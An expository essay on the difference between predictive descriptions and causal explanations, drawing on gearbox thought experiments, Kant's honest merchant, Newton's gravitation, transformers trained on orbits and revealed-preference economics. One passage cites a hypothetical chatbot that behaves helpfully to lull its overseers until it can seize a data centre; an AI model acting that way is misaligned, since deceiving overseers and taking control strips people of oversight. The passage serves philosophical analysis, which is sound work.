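# Predicting what something does and knowing why it does it

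## The distinction and the argument built on it

People want an account of how something behaves for two different purposes, prediction and causal explanation. A predictive account describes the behaviour to expect in given circumstances. A causal account identifies the factors that produce the behaviour, so people can use it to work out what would happen if one of those factors changed. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have long argued over how far the two differ and whether an account that predicts well leaves out anything important.

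*Gears vs Behavior*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a closed box that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Turning the crank spins the wheel. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the best teams combine their work into one very accurate statistical model. Two such boxes could turn the wheel in exactly the same way even if one had three gears inside and the other had five. The model would predict both equally well, but nobody could use it to tell which box is which.

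Much of the time this is harmless, but the post gives two situations in which it isn't. Someone might attach a motor to the crank and turn it faster than any human arm could, so that the input falls outside the range of the measurements. Or the box might have a switch on top that disconnects the gears. If nobody has ever flipped the switch, all the measurements were taken with it in one position, and the model can't be relied on to predict what the box does in the other. A person who opens the lid can see what the switch does.

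In this report, a *description* of behaviour is a rule, table or formula that gives the action for each circumstance and contains nothing about what produces it. The model that won the contest is a description. A system's *policy* is the function from circumstances to actions that the system actually follows. A description is an attempt to write down the policy, usually from a sample, and it can be right about every circumstance in the sample but wrong about others. A *cause* is a factor that would change the behaviour if it were changed while other factors were held fixed. The position of the switch is a cause of the wheel's motion, even though it never varied in the data. A *mechanism* is the parts and steps inside a system by which a cause produces the behaviour, here the gears and the way each turns the next. An *intervention* sets a factor's value from outside instead of only observing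 it. *Underdetermination* occurs when the same observations fit two or more accounts of their causes, as the measurements of crank and wheel fit both three gears and five.

Knowing that something causes an effect is also different from knowing the mechanism. *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of ibuprofen, which the author expects to relieve pain despite having no idea how it works. In the terms above, that expectation is already a causal belief, even without the mechanism, because it is about what would happen if someone took the drug.

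### Observing a factor and setting it

Suppose a shop assistant works under a manager who is in the shop half the time. Whenever she is there, the music is on and the assistant smiles. When she is away there is no music and no smile. Anyone who looks in at a hundred random moments will find about fifty with manager, music and smile together, and about fifty with none of them. So the probability of a smile, given that one hears music, is

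P(smile | music) = 1.

Now a technician switches the music on by remote control and leaves it on, whether or not the manager is in. Suppose that the assistant smiles because of the manager and is indifferent to the music. The manager still turns up half the time, so

P(smile | do(music)) = P(smile | manager in) × P(manager in) + P(smile | manager out) × P(manager out) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The notation do(music) marks the intervention, which is switching the music on by remote control. The two numbers differ because hearing the music was evidence that the manager was in, but switching it on remotely is not.

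The rule for calculating the 0.5 comes from structural equation models, which give each variable an equation stating how it depends on its direct causes. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If an outside intervention lowers the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. A cook who saw a flame of 1 without any intervention would be right to conclude that the gas was low.

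The 0.5 depends on an assumption about why the assistant smiles, and that assumption doesn't come from the hundred observations. Perhaps he doesn't care about the manager and just likes the music. The two accounts compare as follows.

| Probability of a smile when... | Manager causes both music and smile | Manager causes music, music causes smile |
|---|---|---|
| an observer hears music | 1 | 1 |
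| an observer hears no music | 0 | 0 |
| the technician switches the music on | 0.5 | 1 |
| the technician switches the music off | 0.5 | 0 |

A million more observations of the same kind would not help, because the music is never off while the manager is in. If the sound system broke down during one visit in ten, an observer could find the cause without intervening, by checking whether the assistant smiled during the silent visits, provided the breakdowns had nothing to do with his mood. The gap between observing and intervening therefore depends on whether the factor ever varied independently of the other candidates, not on whether someone ran an experiment.

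Philosophers have settled on the idea of a "surgical" intervention, a change that can affect the outcome only through the factor under study. Not every deliberate act qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a barometer and a storm, which go together because atmospheric pressure governs both. Moving the needle by hand should break the connection. But if an experimenter looks up the pressure first and sets the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms. In another example, patients given a useless drug recover because being treated had a placebo effect. Asking the manager to come in and put some music on would also fail the standard, because the manager's presence could itself affect the outcome.

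### The steps of the argument

Put generally, the argument against relying on description alone runs like this:

1. Two systems can behave alike in every circumstance that anyone has observed, and do so from different causes.
2. One description then predicts both of them equally well.
3. Some factor is a cause of the behaviour in one system and not in the other. If that factor changes, the two systems behave differently.
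4. The description is the same for both, so it yields the same prediction for both after the change, and for at least one of them that prediction is wrong.
5. So nobody could have foretold the difference from the description alone.

Shopkeepers are a more familiar example than gearboxes. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. His customers get honest service, but Kant thinks this doesn't show that he acts from duty, since in a busy trade his own advantage requires it. Kant describes only this self-interested merchant, while the philosopher Velleman describes two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants more customers, and the other would like to short-change people and refrains only because it is forbidden.

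A customer who wrote down prices for a year would end up with the same list in either shop. But if a stranger came in who didn't know the prices, would never return and had nobody to complain to, the shopkeeper who was honest for profit would lose his reason to be honest, while the dutiful one would keep his. Kant also mentions a third possible motive, affection for the customers, but dismisses it as unlikely in a merchant. A merchant with that motive would presumably lose his reason to be honest with a customer he disliked.

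Kant draws a similar conclusion. He writes that conformity to the moral law from some other motive is "only contingent and precarious", because such a motive will sometimes produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. "More often" seems too strong for the merchant, who might trade honestly for profit all his life if business stayed good. Kant is mainly concerned with moral worth, not prediction. For the argument about prediction, it is enough that the two motives lead to different prices in some circumstance that could arise.

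The five steps follow logically, but people dispute how much they establish. The answer depends largely on the phrase "every circumstance that anyone has observed". If someone had thrown the switch on the gearbox a few times and recorded its position, the statistical model would have had one more input and would have predicted the result. A defender of description can treat every counterexample this way, by adding the changed factor to the list of circumstances. *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* makes a similar point about a chatbot that answers in a friendly and helpful way, possibly to lull its overseers until it can seize control of a data centre. An account of the chatbot's strategy that covered *every* scenario would have to include what it does once it has the necessary permissions. The post argues that such a detailed description of how the strategy runs will generally also contain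 the reason for it.

That seems right, but accepting it means conceding a good deal. One could add endless factors, such as the weather, the colour of the box or the day of the week, and choosing which to record requires some idea of what the causes are. To supply the extra entry, someone must either have already watched the system in the new circumstance, which leaves nothing to predict, or have worked out the answer from a view about what causes the behaviour.

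Another dispute concerns how bad underdetermination is in practice. Observations from outside can rule out some mechanisms. *Gears vs Behavior* notes that if the wheel's rotation depends only on what the crank is doing now, and not on what it did a moment ago, the box probably contains no flywheel, or only one too small to matter. Background knowledge narrows the field further. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but definite biases, which the frequencies alone described but did not explain. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined the frequencies with common knowledge about dice: they are roughly cubes, the hollowed-out pips remove a little weight from each face, and the last cut in manufacture is the hardest to get even. He concluded that one of the dice, the white one, was slightly short along the axis joining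 the 3 and the 4, and that this and the pips explained all of its bias, an answer that anyone who found the die could check with calipers.

So behaviour and background knowledge together can sometimes reveal a cause. The dice were an easy case because Jaynes had a short list of ways a cube could be lopsided, but few people could write a comparable list of possible causes for an economy's behaviour.

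### When prediction is enough

The argument applies only where a relevant cause might change, and many decisions are not like that. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people. One faces a drought and must know whether dancing causes rain before deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and needs only a forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella to work.

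They put this into a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the decision at a given level of rain. An umbrella is useful in a downpour and useless in sunshine, so evaluating this term requires predicting Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the decision changes the rain, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the forecast matters. A rain dance can help only by bringing rain, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the benefit of dancing depends entirely on its causal effect.

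Their real example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly. An operation costs about $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery, and it is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues took 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, of whom 4.2 per cent died between one and twelve months later. They fitted a model with 3,305 variables, drawn from earlier insurance claims, to two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth of patients the model ranked riskiest, 24.2 per cent died in that period. Without needing to know what the patients died of, the researchers estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile surgeries a year across Medicare and redirect $158 million, but would also delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk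 patients who would have survived.

Relying on a forecast still requires some causal knowledge, as the study's design shows. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. For later deaths, they assumed that the surgery had no effect, just as an umbrella has no effect on the rain. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, and found no significant difference in signs of need such as physiotherapy and visits to doctors for joint pain. Someone has to know that the decision doesn't affect the outcome before a forecast is enough to decide on, and a forecasting model does not supply that knowledge, however accurate it is.

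A correlation can be good enough for predicting an outcome but useless for changing it. Hazard (2021), in *Causal vs Predictive Models, and the Causal Taboo*, gives a simplified example in which children who listen to Mozart later score higher on the SAT, an American college admission test, because children from wealthy families tend to do both. A forecaster can legitimately use Mozart listening to predict scores, but a parent who buys the records to raise a child's score is wasting money.

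People often have to decide whether to trust a trend without knowing its causes. LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency* describes Stuart Armstrong's test for such cases, which *Non-causal models* sets out at length. The test is to imagine history going differently, in ways consistent with what people know about how the world works. A model is suspect if its inputs could easily have changed while the outcome stayed the same, or the reverse. Armstrong applies this to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicts a new jump in economic growth from the spacing and growth rates of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. Different domesticable plants and animals would have shifted the date of farming, but it is hard to see why that should change how difficult it is to build the technology behind the next jump. Moore's law, the regular doubling of measures such as processing speed, fares much better,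 because Armstrong could not think of a modest change that would clearly have broken it.

The test is useful, but a model can pass it because people know too little to challenge it. Armstrong admits that nobody really knows what drives Moore's law, and that this leaves little outside knowledge to bring against it. A trend that people understood better might have looked more fragile. One commenter attributed the whole difference to track record, since Moore's law had about 25 past doublings and Hanson's model had four transitions.

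### What people do with causal information

Causal knowledge can be valuable without people using it well. In *Treating symptoms or root causes*, Müller (2026) tested how well 47 people who knew nothing about trimming horses' hooves used it. Each participant picked the best of six treatments for each of five hoof problems. In one problem, an overgrown hoof wall acts as a lever and tears the neighbouring tissue, and bacteria then get into the cracks and cause an infection called thrush. Disinfecting the hoof clears up the thrush, but it comes back within days unless someone corrects the overgrowth. The amount of causal information varied from problem to problem, from none to a diagram of the full mechanism that included other influences on the hoof.

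With no causal information, 53 per cent of participants chose the treatment that only fixed the symptom. With the full diagram, 47 per cent still did. The share was lowest, at 38 per cent, when participants learned only whether each treatment helped, harmed or did nothing, and not how it worked. Detailed information did raise the share choosing one other treatment, which dealt with a root cause early in the chain but on a different part of the hoof, from 4 per cent to 23 per cent.

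The numbers are small (the fall from 53 to 47 per cent is three people), and Müller reports no significance test for the choices. The participants were also novices. Some may have reasoned, sensibly, that an infected hoof needs disinfecting whatever else is done. Others said afterwards that they had favoured the treatment with the shortest chain because it seemed most directly connected to the problem. The argument concerns what people can infer from causal knowledge, so the result doesn't affect its logic, but it is a reason not to assume that people given a mechanism will draw the inference.

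The two main philosophical objections are more basic. Some hold that prediction is the only test any account can face, a view behind Milton Friedman's defence of economic theories in which people behave *as if* they made elaborate calculations. Others hold that a good description at the right level is already an explanation. The best-known case for this view is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

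## Planets, and the equation that needs no known cause

Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, distinguishes knowing a fact from knowing the "reasoned fact", which includes why it is so. His example is that planets, unlike stars, don't twinkle. We can infer that planets are near from the premises that they don't twinkle and that whatever doesn't twinkle is near. This inference is valid, but it doesn't explain why planets are near. Corfield (2006), in *Knowledge of the Reasoned Fact*, compares it with the reverse argument, that planets are near and near bodies don't twinkle, so planets don't twinkle. The reverse argument explains its conclusion, because nearness stops the twinkling.

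For prediction, it doesn't matter whether an observer starts from a planet's nearness or its lack of twinkling, since either one lets them infer the other. Aristotle remarks that the effect may easily be better known than the cause. In his time, anyone could see whether a light twinkled, but nobody could measure the distance to a planet.

An intervention separates them. Stars twinkle because moving air bends their light. Planets are near enough to appear as tiny discs instead of points, so the flickers from different parts of the disc average out. An astronaut above the atmosphere sees stars that don't twinkle at all, and they are no nearer for it. (Aristotle's own notion of cause is wider than this. Corfield points out that he also asks for the cause of the right angle in a semicircle, which nobody could change.)

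Newton's law of gravitation seems to be a problem for anyone who insists on knowing causes. Astronomers can use it to work out what planets would do in conditions nobody has observed, which a mere description supposedly cannot do. Yet Newton published the law without knowing what causes gravity.

### Three ways to describe an orbit

Greek astronomers modelled a planet as moving round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle. By choosing the sizes and speeds of the circles, they could reproduce the loops that planets make against the stars and predict where the planets would appear next. Stacking enough circles can approximate any smooth repeating path as closely as one likes, so we learn little from a good fit about why a planet takes that path.

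In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with three rules. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the planet's period T is proportional to the cube of a, half the long diameter of its ellipse, so T² = a³ when T is in years and a is in units of the Earth's distance from the sun.

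Newton's law gives the force between two bodies of masses M and m at a distance r:

F = GMm/r²,

where G is a constant. Combined with his laws of motion, it yields Kepler's ellipses for a single planet going round a much heavier sun. The three descriptions can therefore agree closely about where a planet will be next month and still differ about what would happen after a change.

| Change | Epicycles | Kepler's rules | Newton's law |
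|---|---|---|---|
| The sun's mass doubles | No change | No change | The Earth moves to a smaller, longer ellipse, and its year shrinks to 141 days |
| The Earth's mass doubles | No change | No change | Almost no change |
| A new planet arrives | No prediction until someone has tracked it and fitted circles to it; no effect on the others | Its period, given the size of its ellipse; no effect on the others | Its path, given its mass, position and velocity, and its pull on the others |

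The 141 days come from a short calculation. Treat the Earth's present orbit as a circle of radius r = 1, so that its speed v satisfies v² = GM/r. If the sun's mass suddenly became 2M, the Earth would for an instant have the same position and speed as before, but feel twice the pull. Its energy per unit of mass would be

v²/2 − G(2M)/r = GM/2r − 2GM/r = −3GM/2r.

A body on an ellipse round a mass of 2M has energy −G(2M)/2a = −GM/a per unit of mass. Setting the two equal gives a = 2r/3. The Earth would start from the far end of its new ellipse, at distance 1, and since the long diameter is 4/3, it would come within 1/3 of its present distance from the sun. Newton's version of Kepler's third rule has the sun's mass in it, and doubling that mass halves T² for a given a. So

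T² = (2/3)³ / 2 = 4/27,

and T is about 0.385 years, or 141 days. Someone who knew the size of the new ellipse but still used T² = a³ would get 199 days.

The Earth's own mass hardly matters, because m cancels in the acceleration, F/m = GM/r². So Kepler's rules are right in that row of the table, and Newton's law explains why Kepler could leave out the planets' masses.

A new planet does affect the others. If it had a thousandth of the sun's mass, about as much as Jupiter, and was half as far from the Earth as the sun is, it would pull on the Earth with 0.001/0.5² = 0.004 times the sun's force. Astronomers have also worked backwards from such disturbances to find unseen planets. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where another planet had to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

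### Newton's refusal to guess

In the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition of his *Principia* in 1713, Newton admits that he has not found the cause of gravity. He writes "I frame no hypotheses", where a hypothesis is anything he could not deduce from the phenomena. He says "to us it is enough" that gravity exists, acts according to the laws he has set out, and accounts for the motions of the heavens and the sea.

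Newton's rivals, the followers of Descartes, had a mechanism, but their account got the planets' motions wrong. They held that a whirling fluid, or vortex, carries the planets round the sun. Newton objected that the fluid would have to move in two incompatible ways. For planets to sweep out equal areas in equal times, the time each layer of fluid takes to go round would have to grow as the square of its distance from the sun. To satisfy Kepler's third rule, it would have to grow as the distance to the power 3/2. Comets also cross the solar system in all directions on very elongated paths, although a vortex strong enough to carry planets should have swept them along.

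Newton did say what any cause of gravity must be like. It must reach the centres of the sun and planets without weakening, and it must act in proportion to the amount of matter in a body, whereas a mechanical push acts on the surface. Because the farthest points of the planets' orbits stay fixed, he inferred that the force follows the inverse square of the distance exactly, at least as far out as Saturn.

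Newton was less cautious about how the orbits began. He thought the law of gravity could keep the planets on their paths but could not have set them all going the same way in nearly one plane, and he credited that to God. Astronomers now explain the arrangement by the disc of gas and dust from which the planets formed. Newton was right, though, that the law doesn't supply the starting positions and velocities needed to use it.

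### Relations that survive a change

Newton's law leaves out how gravity works, but it includes the masses and the distance between them, which are causes of the motion. Changing the sun's mass or moving a planet would change the orbit, so the law is not merely a description in the sense relevant to this argument.

The philosopher Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, turns this into a general account of which equations explain. He calls a relation invariant if it would continue to hold when other things change, and he distinguishes changes in the background from changes in the quantities that the relation connects. The law of gravitation holds under many background changes, such as changes in the bodies' colour or in the Dow Jones share index. That proves little, because almost any true generalisation holds under some changes. Woodward's example is that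 all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. This would have stayed true whoever had been running China, but it would have become false if someone had put a penny in the pocket, because that would not have turned the penny into a dime.

The important test is therefore to intervene on the quantities in the relation itself. If someone heats a gas in a rigid container, its pressure rises as the gas law PV = nRT predicts, so the law can be used to control the pressure. The same applies to the masses and distances in the law of gravitation, even though nobody can double the sun's mass, because Woodward's test concerns what would happen if the change took place. On his view, such a relation explains because it can be used to answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The law of gravitation, for example, shows when one body will follow an ellipse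 round another and when it will spiral in.

The relation only has to hold under *some* interventions on its quantities, so invariance comes in degrees. If someone moved the Earth to a larger orbit, its year would lengthen as Kepler's third law, T² = a³, requires, so the law carries some causal information. But it fails if the sun's mass changes. Newton's law of gravitation holds in both cases, though it too has limits, since it doesn't exactly predict Mercury's orbit. A mathematical equation can therefore also be causal. It may state a causal relation or a mere coincidence, and we can tell which by asking what changes it would hold under.

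We still need a way to find out which equations would still hold after a change that nobody can make. A table of planetary positions, however long, covers orbits around only one central mass, the sun, but Newton could also use the ten known moons of the Earth, Jupiter and Saturn. In the units used above, T²/a³ is 1 for every planet but about 1,050 for Jupiter's moon Callisto, because Jupiter has about 1/1,050 of the sun's mass. The moons showed the effect of a different central mass without anyone having to change it, much as a faulty sound system could vary the music in the shop.

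Some physicists and mathematicians would resist calling any of this causal. Jeff Morton, commenting on Corfield's post, argues that picking out "the cause" of a glass falling from a table means ignoring almost everything else in its past. If physics is deterministic, he adds, we could work out what happened from the world's future state as well as from its past state. Newton's equations work equally well forward and backward in time, so an astronomer can calculate the Earth's position last January from its position this January. But if the sun's mass doubled today, only the Earth's later positions would change.

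This reply depends on the idea of an intervention, which the equations do not contain. Woodward concedes that intervention is already a causal notion and that he cannot define causes in wholly non-causal terms. So his account won't persuade someone who thinks causation is only a convenient way of talking. But it does show how to tell which equations are safe to use after a change, and the sceptic needs to do that too.

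### Whether a law answers "why"

Many philosophers think a law without a mechanism leaves something unexplained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, they commonly hold that knowing a correct relation between input and output, such as that ibuprofen relieves pain, is not enough. Carl Craver makes the same complaint about a much more detailed account, the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse. He calls it only a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but not to the molecular workings that open and close them.

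Others reply that leaving out detail can be harmless, or even improve an explanation. Michael Strevens gives the example of a breaking window. A complete physical account would include everything that affected the pattern of the fragments, but most of those details make no difference to whether the window broke.

The complaint against Newton is fair as a point about curiosity, and he plainly regarded the cause of gravity as an open question. For predicting orbits, knowing the mechanism would matter only if it showed when the law would fail. The switch on the gearbox was that kind of case, and so was Mercury, whose orbit turns faster than Newton's law predicts by about 43 seconds of arc a century. Le Verrier tried the method that had found Neptune and proposed another unseen planet, but no such planet exists. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the difference with general relativity, in which mass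 curves space and time.

So a deeper theory did show where the older law fails. But it is doubtful that curved spacetime is a mechanism, in the sense of parts that act on one another in steps. Einstein's theory is also a set of equations. They hold over a wider range of conditions than Newton's, but we can still ask why mass curves spacetime.

### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the planets' positions into sequences. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

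Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was only about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stood still.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of those predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when they ran it on a simple predictor that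 had the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of local rules rather than a single law.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so a planet's mass had no effect on any orbit. Newton's formula for the force contains that mass, which the network could not recover from the orbits but the simple predictor received directly. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training, which left only the distance to vary. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces on each orbit, which removed the planet's mass from the problem, and the network still did badly. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, led to another wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).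 The missing masses may explain some of the strange formulas, but not the whole failure.

They tried a smaller version on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems. Most of the results were poor, even though descriptions of Newton's law are common in the text such models learn from. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so part of the task was to recognise that the law applied.

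The researchers gave the network a new quantity to predict, which is a good test of whether it had learned something general, but they never intervened on a star by changing its mass in the middle of a sequence. The simulated stars varied in mass from one system to another, and the network predicted their planets' motion well, presumably because the star's mass can be inferred from the size and period of an orbit. A network that was only continuing a fitted ellipse would make wrong predictions if the star's mass doubled halfway through.

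### Training choices that lead to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the network's failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. One problem was that they had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a separate code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, the codes reflected the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

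Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead of bins. Small errors built up with each step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely prevented this. With both changes, the network predicted orbits better than the best version that used bins.

It still did not settle on Newton's approach until they limited how much of the past it could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

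next position = 2 × present position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Two positions are therefore enough. Liu and colleagues trained networks that saw different numbers of past positions and checked which quantities they could read off from the activity inside, using a simple weighted sum.

| Past positions available | Fit for the gravitational force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
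|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks that saw more of the past thus resembled Kepler, and those that saw less resembled Newton. The Kepler-like networks also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between the networks by their accuracy on these orbits would therefore have picked a Kepler-like one.

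This is good evidence that the earlier failure was not inevitable for transformers. (Vafa and colleagues cite a different kind of network that recovered the law of gravitation once its designers built in Newton's laws of motion.) But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two, so they supplied part of the answer. They also had to know which quantities to look for inside the network, and finding the force there doesn't prove that the network uses it to make its predictions.

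Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the Newtonian structure would cope better with situations unlike its training, but they did not test this. There is reason to doubt that it would cope better with a heavier sun. They gave the sun the same mass in every simulated orbit, so the network had no chance to learn how the force depends on that mass, and two positions are too few to show that the mass has changed. If the sun's mass doubled, the network would keep using the old force.

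## Shoppers whose choices fit a utility function

Economists describe a shopper's choices with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the option she chooses always has the highest number. Many nineteenth-century economists thought the numbers measured something in the mind, such as pleasure. Most later economists treat them as a summary of choices, which makes a utility function a description in the sense used here. Since the 1930s, economists and philosophers have argued over whether economics needs anything more than such a description.

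### Building the function from choices

One way of constructing a utility function works for anything at all. In each circumstance, give the action that the system takes a utility of 1 and every other action a utility of 0. If π(c) is the action taken in circumstance c, then

u(c, a) = 1 if a = π(c), and 0 otherwise.

We can describe any system as maximising utility by assigning the highest utility to whatever it does. This is as true of a stone rolling downhill as of a careful shopper. The description is useless for prediction, because we can't assign utilities in a new circumstance without already knowing what the system will do.

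To get a theory that could turn out wrong, economists assume that the shopper has one fixed ranking of bundles of goods. Prices affect which bundles she can afford but not how she ranks them, and she buys the highest-ranked bundle within her budget. Bart Wilson, writing for Econlib in 2013, describes a consumer who has $4 when apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1. If she buys four oranges when she could have bought two oranges and an apple, she reveals that she prefers the four oranges. Wilson says that her reason for not wanting an apple is her own business and makes no difference to understanding markets. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

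A shopper must make at least two trips to the shop before their choices can conflict with the theory. Here, (x, y) means x apples and y oranges, and prices are listed in the same order.

| | First trip | Second trip |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| She buys | (1, 2), which costs 5 | (2, 1), which costs 5 |
| She could have bought | (2, 1), which costs 4 | (1, 2), which costs 4 |

On the first trip, buying (2, 1) would have left her with 1 to spend, enough for another third of an apple and a third of an orange. So she passed up a bundle with more of both fruits than (2, 1). If she always prefers more fruit to less, (1, 2) must rank strictly above (2, 1). By the same reasoning, her choice on the second trip implies that (2, 1) ranks strictly above (1, 2). No fixed ranking can put each bundle strictly above the other, so no utility function over bundles fits her choices.

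In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that circles of this kind are the only obstacle. A circle is a chain of bundles that leads back to the first, in which the shopper bought each bundle when she could have afforded the next, and at least one bundle cost more than the next would have. A utility function that favours more over less fits a finite list of prices and purchases exactly when the list contains no such circle.

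A utility function that fits a shopper's choices is never the only one that fits. Suppose another shopper has 5 to spend and buys only whole fruit, choosing (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1). Both choices maximise x × y and also √x + √y. But if someone offers her either nine apples or one of each fruit, the first function predicts that she will take one of each, which has a utility of 1, while the apples have 0. The second predicts that she will take the apples, which have a utility of 3, while one of each has 2. So even if the theory is correct, a record of her choices may not settle what she will choose later, quite apart from her motives.

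### Whether everyone is selfish

Everyone maximises a utility function if we assign the utilities after the act, with 1 for what the person did and 0 for the alternatives. A familiar argument concludes from this that everyone is selfish, even a person who gives her savings to famine relief. But that conclusion requires utility to mean the person's own benefit. From a function that ranks giving the money above keeping it, we can tell that she gave, but not whether she did it out of pity, to impress her neighbours or from a sense of duty.

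Wilson describes an experiment in which 67 per cent of people chose $25 for themselves and $15 for somebody else over taking all $40. In another, where the steps before the decision were very different, 97 per cent took all $40. An economist can fit the first result by adding a term for other people's money to the utility function. The same term would fit both people who cared about the other person and people who wanted to look generous to the experimenter, but only the second group would have a reason to choose differently if nobody could see their choice.

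Wilson criticises economists who treat such a term as a discovery about motives. He discusses an experiment in which people gave up money to keep control of a decision, and the researchers attributed this to a "disutility" from being overruled. By the same reasoning, he says, someone who buys an apple as well as oranges must suffer a "noncitrus-y disutility" from having no apple. The comparison works because the choice is the only evidence for the motive that supposedly explains it. In a reply to a reader, Wilson claims that nothing other than the choice could ever establish such a disutility. That seems too pessimistic, because an experimenter could keep the payments the same and vary whether a person or a coin toss overrules the participant.

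Several defenders of utility theory agree that it does not identify the motives behind choices. Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, quotes the economist Herbert Gintis and his co-author Dirk Helbing, who wrote that the rational choice model "expresses" individual preferences but does not "explain" them. The legal scholar Richard Posner said that economic rationality concerns consequences and not intentions. Hodgson argues that utility maximisation is incompatible with real altruism, in which the giver ends up worse off overall. This follows only if utility measures how well off someone is. If utility only ranks options by what she chooses, an act that leaves her worse off can rank highest.

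### The case for stopping at choices

Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in 1938, wanted a theory of consumers that did not use utility as a psychological quantity. Explaining a purchase by its utility is circular when the purchase is the only evidence of the utility. He started from the purchases and required only that they be consistent: a shopper who picks one bundle when she could afford a second never picks the second when she could afford the first. The shopper in the table violates this requirement. From it, Samuelson derived results about how demand responds to prices and incomes, which economists can test against sales figures.

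Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of ignoring mental processes in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He imagines an expert billiard player who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could instantly calculate with them. Friedman says we trust the formulas to predict the shots because the player wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result, not because anyone thinks he does the calculations. Friedman also asks us to suppose that each leaf on a tree seeks the position with the most sunlight, given where its neighbours are. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves will usually grow more densely on the south side of a tree in the northern hemisphere, even though leaves don't seek anything.

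Someone who gives an as-if explanation of this kind is not claiming that the system performs the calculations. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to cover, and should not reject it because its assumptions are unrealistic. He thought it reasonable to treat firms as if they maximised profits, since firms that come nowhere near doing so tend to go out of business.

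But that last argument depends on a cause, competition. It gives no reason to expect near-maximum profits from a firm that the government would rescue, just as the argument about billiards doesn't cover beginners. Friedman also accepts that biologists have a better explanation of the leaves, in which sunlight makes them grow. He prefers it because it belongs to a more general theory that has passed more tests, which he still considers a point about prediction.

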